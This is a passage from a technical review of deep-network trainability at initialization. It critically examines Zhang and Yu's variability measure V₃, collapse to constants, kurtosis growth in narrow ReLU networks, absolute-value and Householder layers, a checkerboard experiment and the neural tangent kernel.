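The correlation formulas require a known activation function and random weights. In *Opening the Black Box* (2024), Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger propose a measurement that requires neither. They train small auxiliary networks, one layer at a time, to reconstruct the input from each layer's activations. They then compute the relative entropy between the input and its reconstruction, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

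How this quantity changes with depth depends on the phase. Away from the phase boundary, it levels off at some depth, and networks deeper than that should be hard to train. Near the boundary, it never levels off, so there is no such cutoff. Relative entropy was numerically unstable, and a related measure based on differential entropy gave more consistent results.

The approach uses actual data and an actual network, so in principle it could work for architectures for which no one has derived ξ_c. Its disadvantage is that it requires training an auxiliary network for every layer. A failed reconstruction is also ambiguous, because the layer may have lost the information or the auxiliary network may be too weak to recover it.

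### Residual connections and normalization

Residual connections keep some of the original signal at every depth. Hayou and colleagues analyzed a ReLU network with a residual connection around each layer and no biases. Each layer changes the correlation between two inputs by a fraction σ_w²/(2 + σ_w²) of the change a plain layer would make. At σ_w² = 2, this fraction is one half, so a residual network can be about twice as deep as a plain one before its inputs become equally similar. At every weight scale, the gap between the correlation and 1 shrinks as 1/l², where l is the depth.

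The signal can still grow too large. In this network, each layer multiplies the mean square by 1 + σ_w²/2, which doubles it when σ_w² = 2. Hanin and Rolnick multiplied each block's output by a scale factor and proved that the mean squared length grows exponentially with the sum of these factors. Deeper residual networks had trouble starting to train on MNIST when all factors equaled 1, but not when the factors shrank quickly from block to block. Bounding the sum also bounds the fluctuations that affect deep, narrow networks. Residual connections thus replace a precise condition on σ_w with a much looser one on the scale of the blocks.

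Normalization relaxes the condition differently. Rescaling the whole signal at every layer keeps q constant at any weight scale, but it does not change the angle between two signals, so it cannot stop inputs from merging on its own. Batch normalization also subtracts each neuron's average over the batch, which removes part of what the inputs have in common and can push them apart again.

In the 200-layer experiments of Hayou and colleagues, adding batch normalization to networks at the boundary reduced accuracy slightly for ReLU and more for ELU, and left the tanh network's accuracy close to chance. They suggest that the first update changes the normalization's scale and shift, so the conditions for stable gradients no longer hold.

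Bassi and colleagues removed normalization and skip connections from a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, because these components can erase the difference between the phases. The simplified network's gradients vanished or exploded depending on the weight scale, as in a fully connected network. They also rescaled the weights of the linear and convolutional layers in an unmodified vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, then trained it further on CIFAR-100. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 both hindered training. This suggests that the weight scale still matters in networks with modern components, but rescaling a trained network also damages what it has learned, which could itself have hindered training.

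## Variability and why it rises and falls with depth

The correlation theory assumes very wide layers, and its experiments vary depth without limiting the number of parameters. Zhang and Yu instead fixed the total number of weights and biases, so deeper networks had to be narrower. They use "variability" to mean how richly the output of a randomly weighted network varies over the input space. They introduced variability in a May 2021 paper, which they later retitled *Multi-layer Perceptron Trainability Explained via Variability*.

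Zhang and Yu first plotted nine random networks at each depth, each with two inputs, two outputs and about 10,000 parameters. Each plot shows the squared length of the output as both inputs range from −1 to 1. With ReLU, the surfaces became more varied as the depth rose from 2 layers to 10 and then 20. They started to flatten at 40 layers, and beyond that all nine were flat. With the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the surfaces had few hills at any depth and were almost flat at 8 layers. The slope of this function is never more than ¼, so it shrinks differences between inputs. The flat surfaces had different heights in different networks. Zhang and Yu call this flattening "collapse to constants".

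### The definition of V₃

Zhang and Yu measure variability with a quantity they call V₃:

V₃ = average over random weights of [ (1/‖f‖²) · ∫ (|∂³f/∂x₁³|² + |∂³f/∂x₂³|²) dx ].

It has four parts:

1. The function f(x) is the squared length of the network's output, which turns the two outputs into a single number.
2. The third derivative of f along each input axis is large where f bends irregularly. The formula squares these derivatives, adds them and integrates over the square.
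3. Dividing by ‖f‖², the squared size of f over the square, removes the overall scale. Doubling the network's output multiplies both ‖f‖² and the integral by 16, so V₃ stays the same.
4. The average covers many random draws of the weights and biases.

Zhang and Yu estimate the derivatives on a grid of 81 × 81 points, which are h = 0.025 apart. A standard estimate uses four neighboring points on a grid line:

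[f(x + 3h) − 3f(x + 2h) + 3f(x + h) − f(x)] / h³.

The formula contains an ordinary average, but the paper used the geometric mean over 1,000 random networks, which is the thousandth root of the product of the 1,000 values. It is zero if any of the values is zero.

Unlike trajectory length, V₃ is zero for a network without activation functions, whatever the size of its weights, because f is then quadratic and its third derivative is zero. V₃ falls when the output contains a large constant part, because the constant increases ‖f‖² without adding bends.

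### The result at 3,300 parameters

Zhang and Yu calculated V₃ for networks with about 3,300 parameters and between 3 and 45 hidden layers, in steps of three. With ReLU activations, V₃ rose to a peak at about 12 layers, declined, and suddenly dropped to zero at 21. With absolute value activations, V₃ was slightly higher overall and also declined after its peak, but was still above zero at 45 layers. They report that the rise and fall is typical of fully connected ReLU networks, though the position and height of the peak depend on the number of parameters and the width.

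The weights had the usual scale, but the biases were drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, unlike in He initialization, which sets them to zero. The weight scale for ReLU is uncertain because the paper gives the standard deviation as √(2/n) in one place and √(1/n) in another. With √(1/n), each ReLU layer would halve the average squared distance between neighboring inputs, while an absolute-value layer with the same weights would preserve it. The comparison is therefore fair only if the ReLU weights had standard deviation √(2/n), which the rest of this section assumes.

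### How V₃ depends on the grid

For ReLU networks, V₃ depends heavily on the grid spacing. This follows from Zhang and Yu's definition, though they do not present it as a result.

Within an activation region, the network is linear, so f is quadratic and its third difference is zero. Only the boundaries between regions therefore contribute to V₃. If the slope of f changes by J at a boundary, a third difference that straddles the boundary is on the order of J/h², and its square J²/h⁴. Three sets of neighboring points straddle each boundary, and each set counts for a length h in the integral. On average, their contributions add up to J²/h³.

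For example, take a network with a single input t that computes 1 + ReLU(t). Its square f is 1 for negative t and (1 + t)² for positive t, so the slope of f jumps from 0 to 2 at t = 0. The numerical integral is about 8,020 with a grid spacing of 0.1, about 64,040 with 0.05 and about 512,080 with 0.025. Each halving of the spacing multiplies the integral by about eight, so it grows without limit as the spacing approaches zero. The integral in the definition is therefore infinite for this network, and only the grid version is finite.

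ReLU networks can still be compared on the same grid, because the factor 1/h³ is the same for all of them. V₃ then measures the total squared change of slope at the boundaries, relative to the size of the function. It is more informative than a region count, since a boundary where the slope barely changes adds almost nothing to it. But V₃ is unsuitable for comparing ReLU with smooth functions such as tanh or the sigmoid. Their V₃ converges as the grid becomes finer, so a fine enough grid will always make ReLU look more variable.

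V₃ also depends on the direction of the axes. It includes only third derivatives along x₁ and x₂, so rotating the inputs can change its value without changing the surface's shape.

### The activation ratio and the rise

Zhang and Yu attribute the rise in variability to the activation ratio, which is the number of neurons divided by the number of parameters. Let M be the number of parameters. If we count only the L square layers and leave out the small layers that connect them to the inputs and outputs, then

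M = L·(n² + n).

Solving this for the width gives

n = (−1 + √(1 + 4M/L)) / 2.

There are L·n neurons, so the activation ratio is

L·n / (L·(n² + n)) = 1/(n + 1).

The published solution for n has +1 where it should have −1, and the published formula for the ratio lacks a factor of ½. At 12 layers, that formula gives about 0.124, roughly twice the correct value. The published findings that the ratio increases with depth and increases fastest at the start are still correct.

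| Hidden layers | Width | Neurons | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.1 | 80 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 16.1 | 193 | 0.059 |
| 21 | 12.0 | 253 | 0.077 |
| 45 | 8.1 | 364 | 0.110 |

For a fully connected network, the activation ratio depends only on the width, so a high ratio just means that the network is narrow. At a fixed number of parameters, making the network four times as deep roughly halves its width and doubles the number of neurons.

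V₃ may rise mainly because the network has more layers, rather than because having more neurons per parameter creates more boundaries. When a neuron switches, the slopes in the next layer change in proportion to the neuron's outgoing weights, which have variance 2/n in a layer of n neurons. The squared change is therefore proportional to 1/n, so the layer's n neurons together should contribute about the same amount to V₃ at any width. This is a rough estimate, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because depth and activation ratio always increase together when the number of parameters is fixed. Varying the width at a fixed depth would separate them.

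Other architectures can have a high activation ratio without being narrow. Zhang and Yu point to convolutional networks, which use the same few weights at every position in an image. For example, a convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,928 parameters and, on a 32 × 32 image, 65,536 neurons, so its ratio is about 1.8. Zhang and Yu suggest that high activation ratios contribute significantly to the success of convolutional networks, but they do not test this, and these networks also benefit from being designed for images.

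### Collapse to constants and the C-matrix

To explain the fall, Zhang and Yu compare two products of matrices. The first, which they call the G-matrix, is the familiar product of weights and slopes that determines the size of gradients. At an input x, it is

G = D_L W_L ⋯ D_1 W_1,

where D_l is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(z_l). (They define both of their matrices as the transposes of the products given here.)

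The C-matrix is the same product for a pair of inputs x and x′. It replaces the slope of each neuron with the average slope between the two pre-activations z and z′:

(φ(z) − φ(z′)) / (z − z′),

or 1 if z and z′ are equal. The difference between the two signals in the last hidden layer is then exactly

h_L(x) − h_L(x′) = C · (x − x′).

The proof goes layer by layer. As in the proof for trajectory length, the biases cancel, so the difference in pre-activations is W_l times the difference in the previous layer's activations. By definition, multiplying this by the average slopes gives the difference in activations. The formula holds however far apart the inputs are, whereas the gradient describes only the behavior very close to one input.

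The small network with two layers of two neurons shows how much the gradient can differ from the same product computed with average slopes. Its inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) have outputs 2 and −2, a difference of 4. In each layer, the first neuron is on for one input and off for the other, with pre-activations of 1 and −1, so its average slope is ½. The second neuron has an average slope of 1. Multiplying the average slopes and all the weights together, including the output weights, gives (−0.5, −4.5), and the product of this with the input difference (1, −1) is 4, the actual difference in outputs. The gradients at the two inputs are (3, −11) and (−1, −1), which would give differences of 14 and 0.

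If the C-matrix is close to zero for every pair of inputs, the network has collapsed to a constant. This constant can be nonzero because the bias terms still contribute to the output. Such a network puts almost every input in the same class, the initial bias that Bassi and colleagues describe.

Zhang and Yu calculated the C-matrix and the two G-matrices for a random pair of inputs in ReLU networks with up to 1,000 layers. They recorded each matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The norms rose and fell together as depth increased, but the C-matrix's norm was about a hundred times smaller than the others. They conclude that collapse to constants can be the main reason deep networks become untrainable, ahead of vanishing gradients.

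A gap of this size is roughly consistent with the correlation recursion. In a very wide ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, two perpendicular inputs are less than 1 percent of their original distance apart after 1,000 layers, while the average squared gradient stays the same. But Zhang and Yu show only one typical pair, and the gap alone does not prove that merging stops training. Once two inputs have almost merged, nearly every neuron is either on for both or off for both, so each further layer affects the C-matrix and the G-matrices in almost the same way. In narrow networks, both kinds of matrix can then shrink a great deal. The dropout experiments by Schoenholz and colleagues are stronger evidence that merging and gradient size are separate problems.

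### Biases and the fall

The biases in Zhang and Yu's experiments contribute to the fall in V₃. With σ_w² = 2, the biases make the signal grow with depth but leave the average squared distance between neighboring inputs unchanged, so the differences between inputs become smaller relative to the signal.

In a very wide network, the gap between the correlation and 1 approaches about 11/l² after l layers, compared with about 44/l² without biases. V₃ divides by the size of the whole function, so it falls as this gap shrinks. The peak might come at a greater depth in networks with smaller biases, but Zhang and Yu used the same bias variance throughout.

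### Narrow layers and exact collapse

Width also falls as depth increases in these experiments, and narrow layers make collapse more likely. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the kurtosis of the output of networks without biases. For a quantity with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if most values are close to zero and a few are very large.

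They derived a recursion for the kurtosis of each layer's pre-activations. For ReLU and normally distributed weights, it simplifies to multiplication by 1 + 5/n per layer. Over 12 layers of width 16, the kurtosis grows 26-fold, and over 21 layers of width 12 it grows about 1,500-fold. Since He initialization keeps the variance constant, a rising kurtosis is another sign that typical signals shrink in narrow networks, as Kogler and colleagues found for leaky ReLU. They proved that the kurtosis grows without limit for any network whose width is at least 2 and stays below some maximum, whatever the distribution of the weights. (The distribution must be symmetric and have the variance that He initialization requires.)

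Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues conclude that the variance of the output over a finite dataset must approach zero. Their argument treats the outputs for different examples as independent, although all the examples pass through the same random weights. Their simulations still support the conclusion. For each of several initialization methods, they created 10,000 random networks with 100 layers of width 10 and passed the whole CIFAR-10 training set through them. With He, Xavier and orthogonal initialization, at least 90 percent of the networks had an output variance below 0.001 after 80 layers.

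In separate tests, networks with very high kurtosis had low accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after 500 training steps. These networks were also the deepest and narrowest, so the tests do not show that kurtosis caused the low accuracy.

V₃ would not detect this shrinkage in a network without biases, because it ignores the scale of the output. With biases, the part of the signal that depends on the input shrinks while each layer adds a new constant. The output of a deep, narrow network is then close to a constant, so V₃ is low.

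V₃ drops to exactly zero at 21 layers for a separate reason. According to Zhang and Yu, at least one of the 1,000 networks had a constant output, which makes the geometric mean zero. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018) proved in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* that, with probability 1, a random ReLU network is constant only if some hidden layer outputs zero for every input, so that later layers receive no information about the input.

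Such a network cannot recover through training, because the gradient is zero for every weight and bias up to and including the layer that is off. Only the later parameters can change, so the network ends up outputting the best constant, which is the mean of the target for squared error and the median for absolute error.

The probability is easy to calculate for a single input. Each neuron is off with probability ½, so a whole layer is off with probability 2^(−n). The probability that at least one of L layers is off is

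1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^L.

For nine hidden layers of width 2, this is 92 percent. Lu and colleagues trained networks of this size to compute |x|, which a single layer of two neurons can represent exactly. About 90 percent of the networks collapsed to the mean, and changing the initialization or the optimizer did not help. Batch normalization could prevent the collapse, but weight normalization, which rescales the weights instead of the signal, could not.

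The table applies these formulas to networks with 3,300 parameters. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues' recursion also covers the absolute value, which is leaky ReLU with a negative slope of −1. For the absolute value, the kurtosis grows by a factor of only 1 + 2/n per layer.

| Hidden layers | Width | ReLU networks per 1,000 with a layer off at a given input | Growth of kurtosis, ReLU | Growth of kurtosis, absolute value |
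|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | about 0 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 16 | 0.2 | 26 times | 4 times |
| 21 | 12 | 5 | 1,500 times | 25 times |
| 45 | 8 | 161 | 3 billion times | 23,000 times |

For any given input, about five in a thousand 21-layer networks have a layer that is off. Fewer have a layer that is off over the whole square, but signals from different inputs are so similar in a deep network that a layer that is off for one input is often off for all of them. A sample of 1,000 networks of about this depth is therefore quite likely to include a constant one.

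The gradual decline after 12 layers is therefore better evidence of collapse than the sudden zero at 21, which does not mark a depth at which networks in general stop varying. If V₃ used an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, one constant network would have lowered it by only about 0.1 percent. With more samples, the zero would probably appear at a shallower depth, because every finite ReLU network has some chance of being constant. For the same reason, the exact geometric mean over all possible weights is zero at every depth.

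### The absolute value

A layer of absolute values cannot switch off, because its slope is always 1 or −1. If the square weight matrices are invertible, as random matrices almost always are, the hidden layers preserve at least some information about small changes in the input. The absolute-value networks therefore avoid the zeros that affect the geometric mean for ReLU networks, even if their outputs vary very little.

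Zhang and Yu explain the advantage differently. They calculate the probability that an activation function preserves the distance between two pre-activations in every neuron of a layer with n neurons. ReLU preserves the distance only if both values are positive, and the absolute value preserves it whenever they have the same sign. If each value is positive with probability ½, the probabilities are 4^(−n) for ReLU and 2^(−n) for the absolute value.

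The calculation assumes that the two pre-activations are independent, but they come from the same weights, and in a collapsing network they are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the two values have the same sign with probability 0.86 instead of 0.5. For a layer of width 16, the probability that the absolute value preserves every distance is then about 8 percent, compared with 1 in 65,536 under independence. The probability for ReLU also increases, and at width n the absolute value is still 2^n times as likely to preserve every distance. But this comparison doesn't account for the initial weights, which are √2 times as large in ReLU networks as in absolute-value networks to compensate for the neurons that are off.

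With this compensation, the absolute value merges inputs faster than ReLU in very wide networks. Since ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, the correlation after a ReLU layer without biases is halfway between the previous correlation and the one an absolute-value layer would produce. A single layer raises the correlation between perpendicular inputs from 0 to 0.32 for ReLU and to 0.64 for the absolute value, because the absolute value's outputs are all positive and so different inputs produce signals with a large part in common.

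The advantage of the absolute value therefore seems to come from narrow layers. The random stretching factor from the trajectory-length calculation has the same average for both functions, but its variance is 5/n for ReLU and 2/n for the absolute value. In a typical network, the logarithm of the length falls by about 5/(4n) per layer for ReLU and 1/(2n) for the absolute value. After 1,000 layers of width 100, a typical difference would shrink by a factor of about 270,000 with ReLU but only about 150 with the absolute value.

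Zhang and Yu measured a gap of similar size. At 1,000 layers, the C-matrix was more than a thousand times smaller for ReLU than for the absolute value. They do not state the width of these networks, so the example shows only that random variation in narrow layers is large enough to explain the gap.

### Orthogonal weights

Zhang and Yu repeated their calculation of V₃ with orthogonal weight matrices. The values for ReLU were slightly higher, but the profile was the same. For the absolute value, V₃ stayed high, with no noticeable decline up to 45 layers. As Massucco and colleagues showed, combining orthogonal weights with the absolute value preserves the size of gradients exactly, so the random variation between layers disappears.

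The same two researchers, Yu and Zhang (2021), developed this combination further in *A Lightweight and Gradient-Stable Neural Layer*. They showed that a continuous, nonlinear activation function whose slope is always 1 or −1 must consist of straight pieces, and that if it has only one kink, it must be the absolute value function, apart from shifts and a change of sign.

The stable gradients do not rule out collapse, even with orthogonal weights. Such a layer never increases the distance between two inputs and can reduce it, because the absolute value discards the sign. For example, it maps both 1 and −1 to 1. The gradient has size 1 at both points, but the C-matrix for the pair is zero.

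For the weights, Yu and Zhang use a Householder matrix, which reflects its input in a hyperplane:

H = I − 2uuᵀ/(uᵀu).

The weight matrix is orthogonal and depends only on the vector u, so a layer of width n has 2n parameters instead of n² + n. Its activation ratio is ½ at every width, so using this matrix can raise the ratio without making the network narrower.

Networks with these layers were trained on a quarter of the grid points in an 8 by 8 checkerboard pattern, and their accuracy was measured on the rest. Each network had 20 layers of width 100.

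| Weights | Absolute value | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Householder | 99.2% | 66.2% |
| Penalized to stay nearly orthogonal | 86.7% | 75.5% |

With ordinary weights, the absolute value reached 85.3 percent, no better than the 85 to 87 percent typical of ordinary fully connected networks in the paper's other tests. On a second task, fitting a sum of slow and fast sine waves, ordinary networks had a test loss of about 0.37 with either activation function, while the Householder network's was 0.034. The activation function with the higher variability at initialization therefore did not generalize better by itself. The large improvement also required the Householder weights, which change both the number of parameters and the set of functions the network can compute.

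## Whether variability predicts training success

If variability reflects trainability, networks should train best at the depth where V₃ peaks. Zhang and Yu tested this on an artificial task and found that the best depth for training roughly matches the depth of the V₃ peak. They conclude that high variability is a good indicator of high trainability. However, they used only one task and always changed depth and width together.

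### The checkerboard experiment

The task uses the same grid of 81 × 81 points (6,561 in total) on which Zhang and Yu calculated V₃. The grid contains an 8 by 8 checkerboard of squares with 81 points each, labeled 0 or 1 in alternation. The other 1,377 points lie on the one-point-wide lines that separate and surround the squares, and all have the label 0. A network that always outputs 0 is therefore right 60.5 percent of the time.

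Zhang and Yu trained ReLU networks on a random quarter of the points (1,640) and tested them on the rest. The networks had about 1,600, 2,400 or 3,200 parameters and between 2 and 31 hidden layers. At 3,200 parameters, the width fell from about 40 to about 10 as depth increased. The biases again started with variance 1.

Each run took 40,000 steps of gradient descent on the squared error. Zhang and Yu tried ten initial learning rates from 0.001 to 1 and reduced each rate three times during training. They kept the result with the lowest training error, even if it came from the middle of a run, and repeated everything for ten random starts. A badly chosen learning rate alone is therefore unlikely to explain a poor result.

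At all three sizes, training and test accuracy rose with depth and then fell. The networks with 3,200 parameters did best at 10 to 15 layers, a range that includes the depth of about 12 layers where V₃ peaked in networks with 3,300 parameters. Near the best depths, networks with more parameters than training points seemed to reach the global optimum almost every time. Extra parameters made training easier but did not always improve test results.

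Zhang and Yu argue that a network whose output varies more over the input space is also more sensitive to changes in its weights, so gradient descent encounters fewer local traps. They inferred this from the training results and did not measure sensitivity to weight changes separately.

### Could the networks represent the board?

Nearly all the networks can represent the checkerboard, as we can show by choosing their weights by hand. The shallow ones among them must therefore have done worse for some other reason.

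Let a(x₁) be 1 in the odd columns of the board, −1 in the even columns and 0 on the lines. Define b(x₂) in the same way for the rows. If the squares with label 1 are those where a and b agree, then at every grid point

label = ReLU(a + b − 1) + ReLU(−a − b − 1).

Replacing b with −b gives the opposite coloring. Along its axis, a is piecewise linear with 16 kinks, so 17 ReLU neurons can compute it, and b needs another 17. A network with two hidden layers, with 34 neurons in the first and 2 in the second, can therefore fit all 6,561 points exactly. The two-layer network with 3,200 parameters was wide enough to do this.

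Deeper networks can represent the board with narrower layers by first folding it along the middle of a row and a column, so that squares land on squares of the same color. Every network in the experiment with at least three layers could represent the whole board this way. The weights must be large because a and b change from 0 to 1 within a single grid step, and random initialization would almost never produce such weights.

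The differences in training accuracy therefore come from how well gradient descent found a solution, not from whether one existed. The experiment supports Zhang and Yu on this point because it measures trainability.

### Two broad peaks

The agreement between the peaks is less precise than it looks. Zhang and Yu calculated V₃ only at every third depth, so its true peak could be a layer or two away from 12, and the best training results cover a range of six depths. They report V₃ at only one of the three sizes, although they note that its peak moves when the number of parameters changes. If V₃ predicts training success, the best depth for training should move with that peak. Calculating V₃ at 1,600 and 2,400 parameters would have tested this without any further training.

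When the number of parameters is fixed, increasing depth also increases the number of neurons and L/n, the sum of 1/width over the layers, which Hanin and Rolnick used to predict when networks start training. If one quantity helps training and another harms it, performance can peak at an intermediate depth regardless of how V₃ changes.

For example, we can multiply the number of neurons by e^(−5L/(8n)), the factor by which depth reduces the average length of a curve in a random ReLU network. No one has proposed this product as a measure of trainability, and it doesn't account for the biases or the task. The table gives its values for networks with 3,200 parameters.

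| Hidden layers | Width | L/n | Neurons × e^(−5L/(8n)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.5 | 0.05 | 77 |
| 6 | 22.6 | 0.27 | 115 |
| 9 | 18.4 | 0.49 | 122 |
| 12 | 15.8 | 0.76 | 118 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 1.06 | 109 |
| 21 | 11.9 | 1.77 | 82 |
| 31 | 9.7 | 3.21 | 40 |

The product peaks at 9 layers and stays within 10 percent of its maximum from 6 to 14 layers. This is slightly too shallow, but the product nearly matches the training results even though it is an arbitrary formula unrelated to bends in the output. A single broad peak in roughly the right place is therefore weak evidence for V₃.

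### What a better test would vary

A better test would vary width at a fixed depth and depth at a fixed width. Yu and Zhang did this on the same checkerboard in their later work on Householder layers, training more than 200 ordinary networks with widths from 20 to 100 and depths from 2 to 30. None exceeded 87 percent test accuracy, even with skip connections, whereas a Householder network with only 400 parameters was almost perfect.

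However, they report neither V₃ nor training error for these networks, so the results cannot show whether variability predicts trainability. Test accuracy also depends heavily on the thin lines. A network that classified every square correctly but only half of the points on the lines would score 89.5 percent. An ordinary network could fit its training points perfectly and still do poorly on the lines, because the training set omits three quarters of the points on them.

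Another useful test would be to change the weight scale while keeping the architecture fixed. V₃ does not depend on the scale of the output, so it cannot reveal an exploding signal. At σ_w² = 4, twelve wide ReLU layers multiply the mean squared distance between neighboring inputs by about 4,000. V₃ would probably not fall, and might rise, because the biases would be smaller relative to the signal. If such networks trained worse at ordinary learning rates, V₃ would not show why.

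Chaotic tanh networks should have high variability, yet Bassi and colleagues found that these networks learned worse than networks at the boundary. Higher variability therefore probably did not mean better training in their experiments, although the researchers did not calculate V₃.

The most direct test would compare random initializations of the same architecture. If those with higher V₃ reached a lower training error, differences in depth, width or activation ratio could not explain the result. Zhang and Yu already had ten initializations for each architecture, although ten is a small sample for detecting a modest effect.

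The test should also include other tasks. A checkerboard changes label many times over a small area, which may favor networks whose output already varies a lot. A smooth target might favor a different depth. The checkerboard task also has only two inputs, so its results provide little evidence about images or other data with hundreds of inputs.

Few researchers seem to have followed up on the idea. Yu and Zhang's later paper mentions variability in a single sentence, as a reason to prefer the absolute value over ReLU. No one outside the original two researchers appears to have published a replication.

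### Layers that switch off

V₃ drops suddenly to zero at 21 layers, which a single constant network can cause. Training success should not drop in the same way. If each neuron is off with an estimated probability of ½, the chance that at least one of ten random starts has a layer that is entirely off at a given input is only about 5 percent.

At 31 layers, the same estimate is about 4 percent for networks with 3,200 parameters but 26 percent for those with 1,600, because the smaller networks are only about 7 neurons wide. The share of networks that are off across the whole board must be lower. Inactive layers could explain some of the failures among the smallest and deepest networks, but they cannot explain much of the decline in the larger ones.

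Layers that are almost off are more common. If only one neuron in a layer is on, the output near that input can vary in only one direction. The probability that at least one of L layers has at most one active neuron is

1 − (1 − (n + 1)/2^n)^L.

This is about 0.3 percent for 12 layers of width 16, 6 percent for 21 layers of width 12, and 28 percent for 31 layers of width 10. This loss of directions grows gradually with depth, unlike the sudden zero in V₃.

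*Dying ReLU and Initialization* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, 2019) proved that a random ReLU network becomes inactive with probability approaching 1 as its depth goes to infinity. The simple estimate agrees, but it also shows that this happens slowly unless the network is very narrow. At width 12, it takes about 2,800 layers for the chance of an inactive layer at a given input to reach 50%. Each additional neuron per layer doubles this depth, so increasing width with the logarithm of depth is enough to keep the risk low. Controlling random fluctuations in the signal takes much more width, which must grow roughly in proportion to depth.

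*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of inactivity and an initialization scheme that prevents it. With zero biases, the inputs that switch off a whole layer form a convex cone with its tip at the origin, such as a wedge in the plane. The checkerboard surrounds the origin, so random weights without biases almost never switch off the first layer over the whole board. Later layers are more likely to switch off because their inputs come from a ReLU layer, so they are never negative and occupy only part of the space around the origin.

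Even a shallow network can start out with constant output. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) excludes from its experiments ReLU networks with three or four layers that were trained on squared error and had a ReLU or maximum function at the output, because they often started out constant. At a given input, a single ReLU output neuron outputs zero in about half of random initializations, however wide the earlier layers are. Milkert and colleagues found that initializing the weights from an alternative distribution called RAAI made inactive layers much less likely but did not eliminate them.

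### Constant outputs and informative gradients

A constant output does not always prevent training. *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies narrow networks with one hidden layer and no biases whose output starts at exactly zero for every input. Half of the neurons start with random weights. Each of the others has the same incoming weights as one of these neurons but outgoing weights of the opposite sign, so the two halves cancel. V₃ is undefined for such a network because the output's bends and size are both zero.

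The network can still learn, because its hidden neurons respond differently to different inputs. When an incoming weight changes, the two halves no longer cancel, and the output changes by a different amount for each training example. In the collapse that Zhang and Yu describe, by contrast, the hidden signals have become almost identical. A measure based only on the output cannot distinguish these two cases.

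Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proved that such a network can fit s training examples with m inputs each if its width is at least 2s/m. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 inputs each, this is only about 33 neurons. The theorem covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not ReLU, and assumes that the inputs come independently from a continuous distribution. The proof has three main steps:

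1. Record how the output for each example responds to each incoming weight. With probability 1, the resulting matrix of derivatives has full rank, so no example's response is a combination of the others.
2. Tiny changes to the incoming weights can therefore produce any pattern of sufficiently small outputs, including a scaled-down copy of the labels.
3. Multiplying all the outgoing weights by the same factor then enlarges this copy until it matches the labels exactly.

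A solution therefore exists with incoming weights very close to the starting ones, although the outgoing weights may need to be very large. In the checkerboard experiment, m is 2 and s is 1,640, so the theorem requires 1,640 neurons. The theorem is useful for narrow networks only when there are many inputs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary training performed badly on narrow networks. They suggest that the weights of a narrow network move far from their starting values and can get stuck where the matrix of derivatives no longer has full rank. In a very wide network, the weights can stay close to their starting values, where the matrix has full rank.

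Examples can also become harder to distinguish after training starts. Fully connected networks often go through an early phase in which the loss barely falls while the hidden features of different examples become more similar. The loss then drops. For the checkerboard, the best constant output is about 0.4, the average label, so a network could stay near this value during the early phase before it starts to learn the squares. V₃ at initialization does not show whether a network will enter this phase or how long the phase will last.

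The training method matters too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues restricted the incoming weights to a region around their starting values, moving them back whenever a gradient step took them outside it. They proved that any point in this region that satisfies the standard conditions for a constrained optimum is close to a global minimum, but not that the method reaches such a point. In their experiments, the method trained narrow networks considerably better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

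## The neural tangent kernel as a direct measure of trainability

The neural tangent kernel measures how a training step on one example changes the network's output on others. It compares gradients instead of outputs, so unlike V₃ it can distinguish a collapsed network from one that starts with zero output but can still learn. In very wide networks, it determines how quickly gradient descent reduces the training error, which links it more directly to trainability than the other measures.

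### From gradients to training speed

For two inputs x and x′, the kernel multiplies the two gradients together, parameter by parameter, and adds up the products:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ ∂f(x)/∂θ · ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

For s training examples, these values form an s × s matrix K. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and write e_j = f(x_j) − y_j for the error on example j. One step of gradient descent then works as follows:

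1. Each parameter θ changes by −η · Σ_j e_j · ∂f(x_j)/∂θ, where η is the learning rate.
2. If the step is small, the output for example i changes by the sum of these parameter changes, each multiplied by ∂f(x_i)/∂θ. This comes to −η · Σ_j K_ij · e_j.
3. The list of errors e therefore becomes e − ηKe.
4. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor called its eigenvalue λ_i. The step multiplies the part of the error along this eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_i.

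If K stays constant during training, this part of the error after t small steps is about exp(−ηλ_i t) times its original size. K does stay constant in the limit of infinite width. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) explains that each weight in a very wide network has to move only slightly, because many small changes add up to a large change in the output, and the gradients hardly change.

The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. If η is above 2/λ_max, the factor 1 − ηλ_max is below −1, so that part of the error grows with every step. The smallest eigenvalue then determines how long training takes. At η = 1/λ_max, the slowest part of the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/κ per step, where

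κ = λ_max/λ_min

is the condition number. Reducing this part a hundredfold takes about 4.6κ steps.

### Two nearly identical examples

If the gradients of two examples have length 1 and inner product c ≥ 0, then K has ones on the diagonal and c elsewhere. Its eigenvectors correspond to the average of the two errors, with eigenvalue 1 + c, and their difference, with eigenvalue 1 − c. The condition number is therefore (1 + c)/(1 − c).

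Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, both outputs start at 0, and c is 0.99. With η = 1/λ_max, the first step corrects the average and moves both outputs to about ½. The network must then separate the outputs, and because κ is 199, it takes about 900 steps to reduce the remaining error by 99 percent. At c = 0.999, it takes about 9,200.

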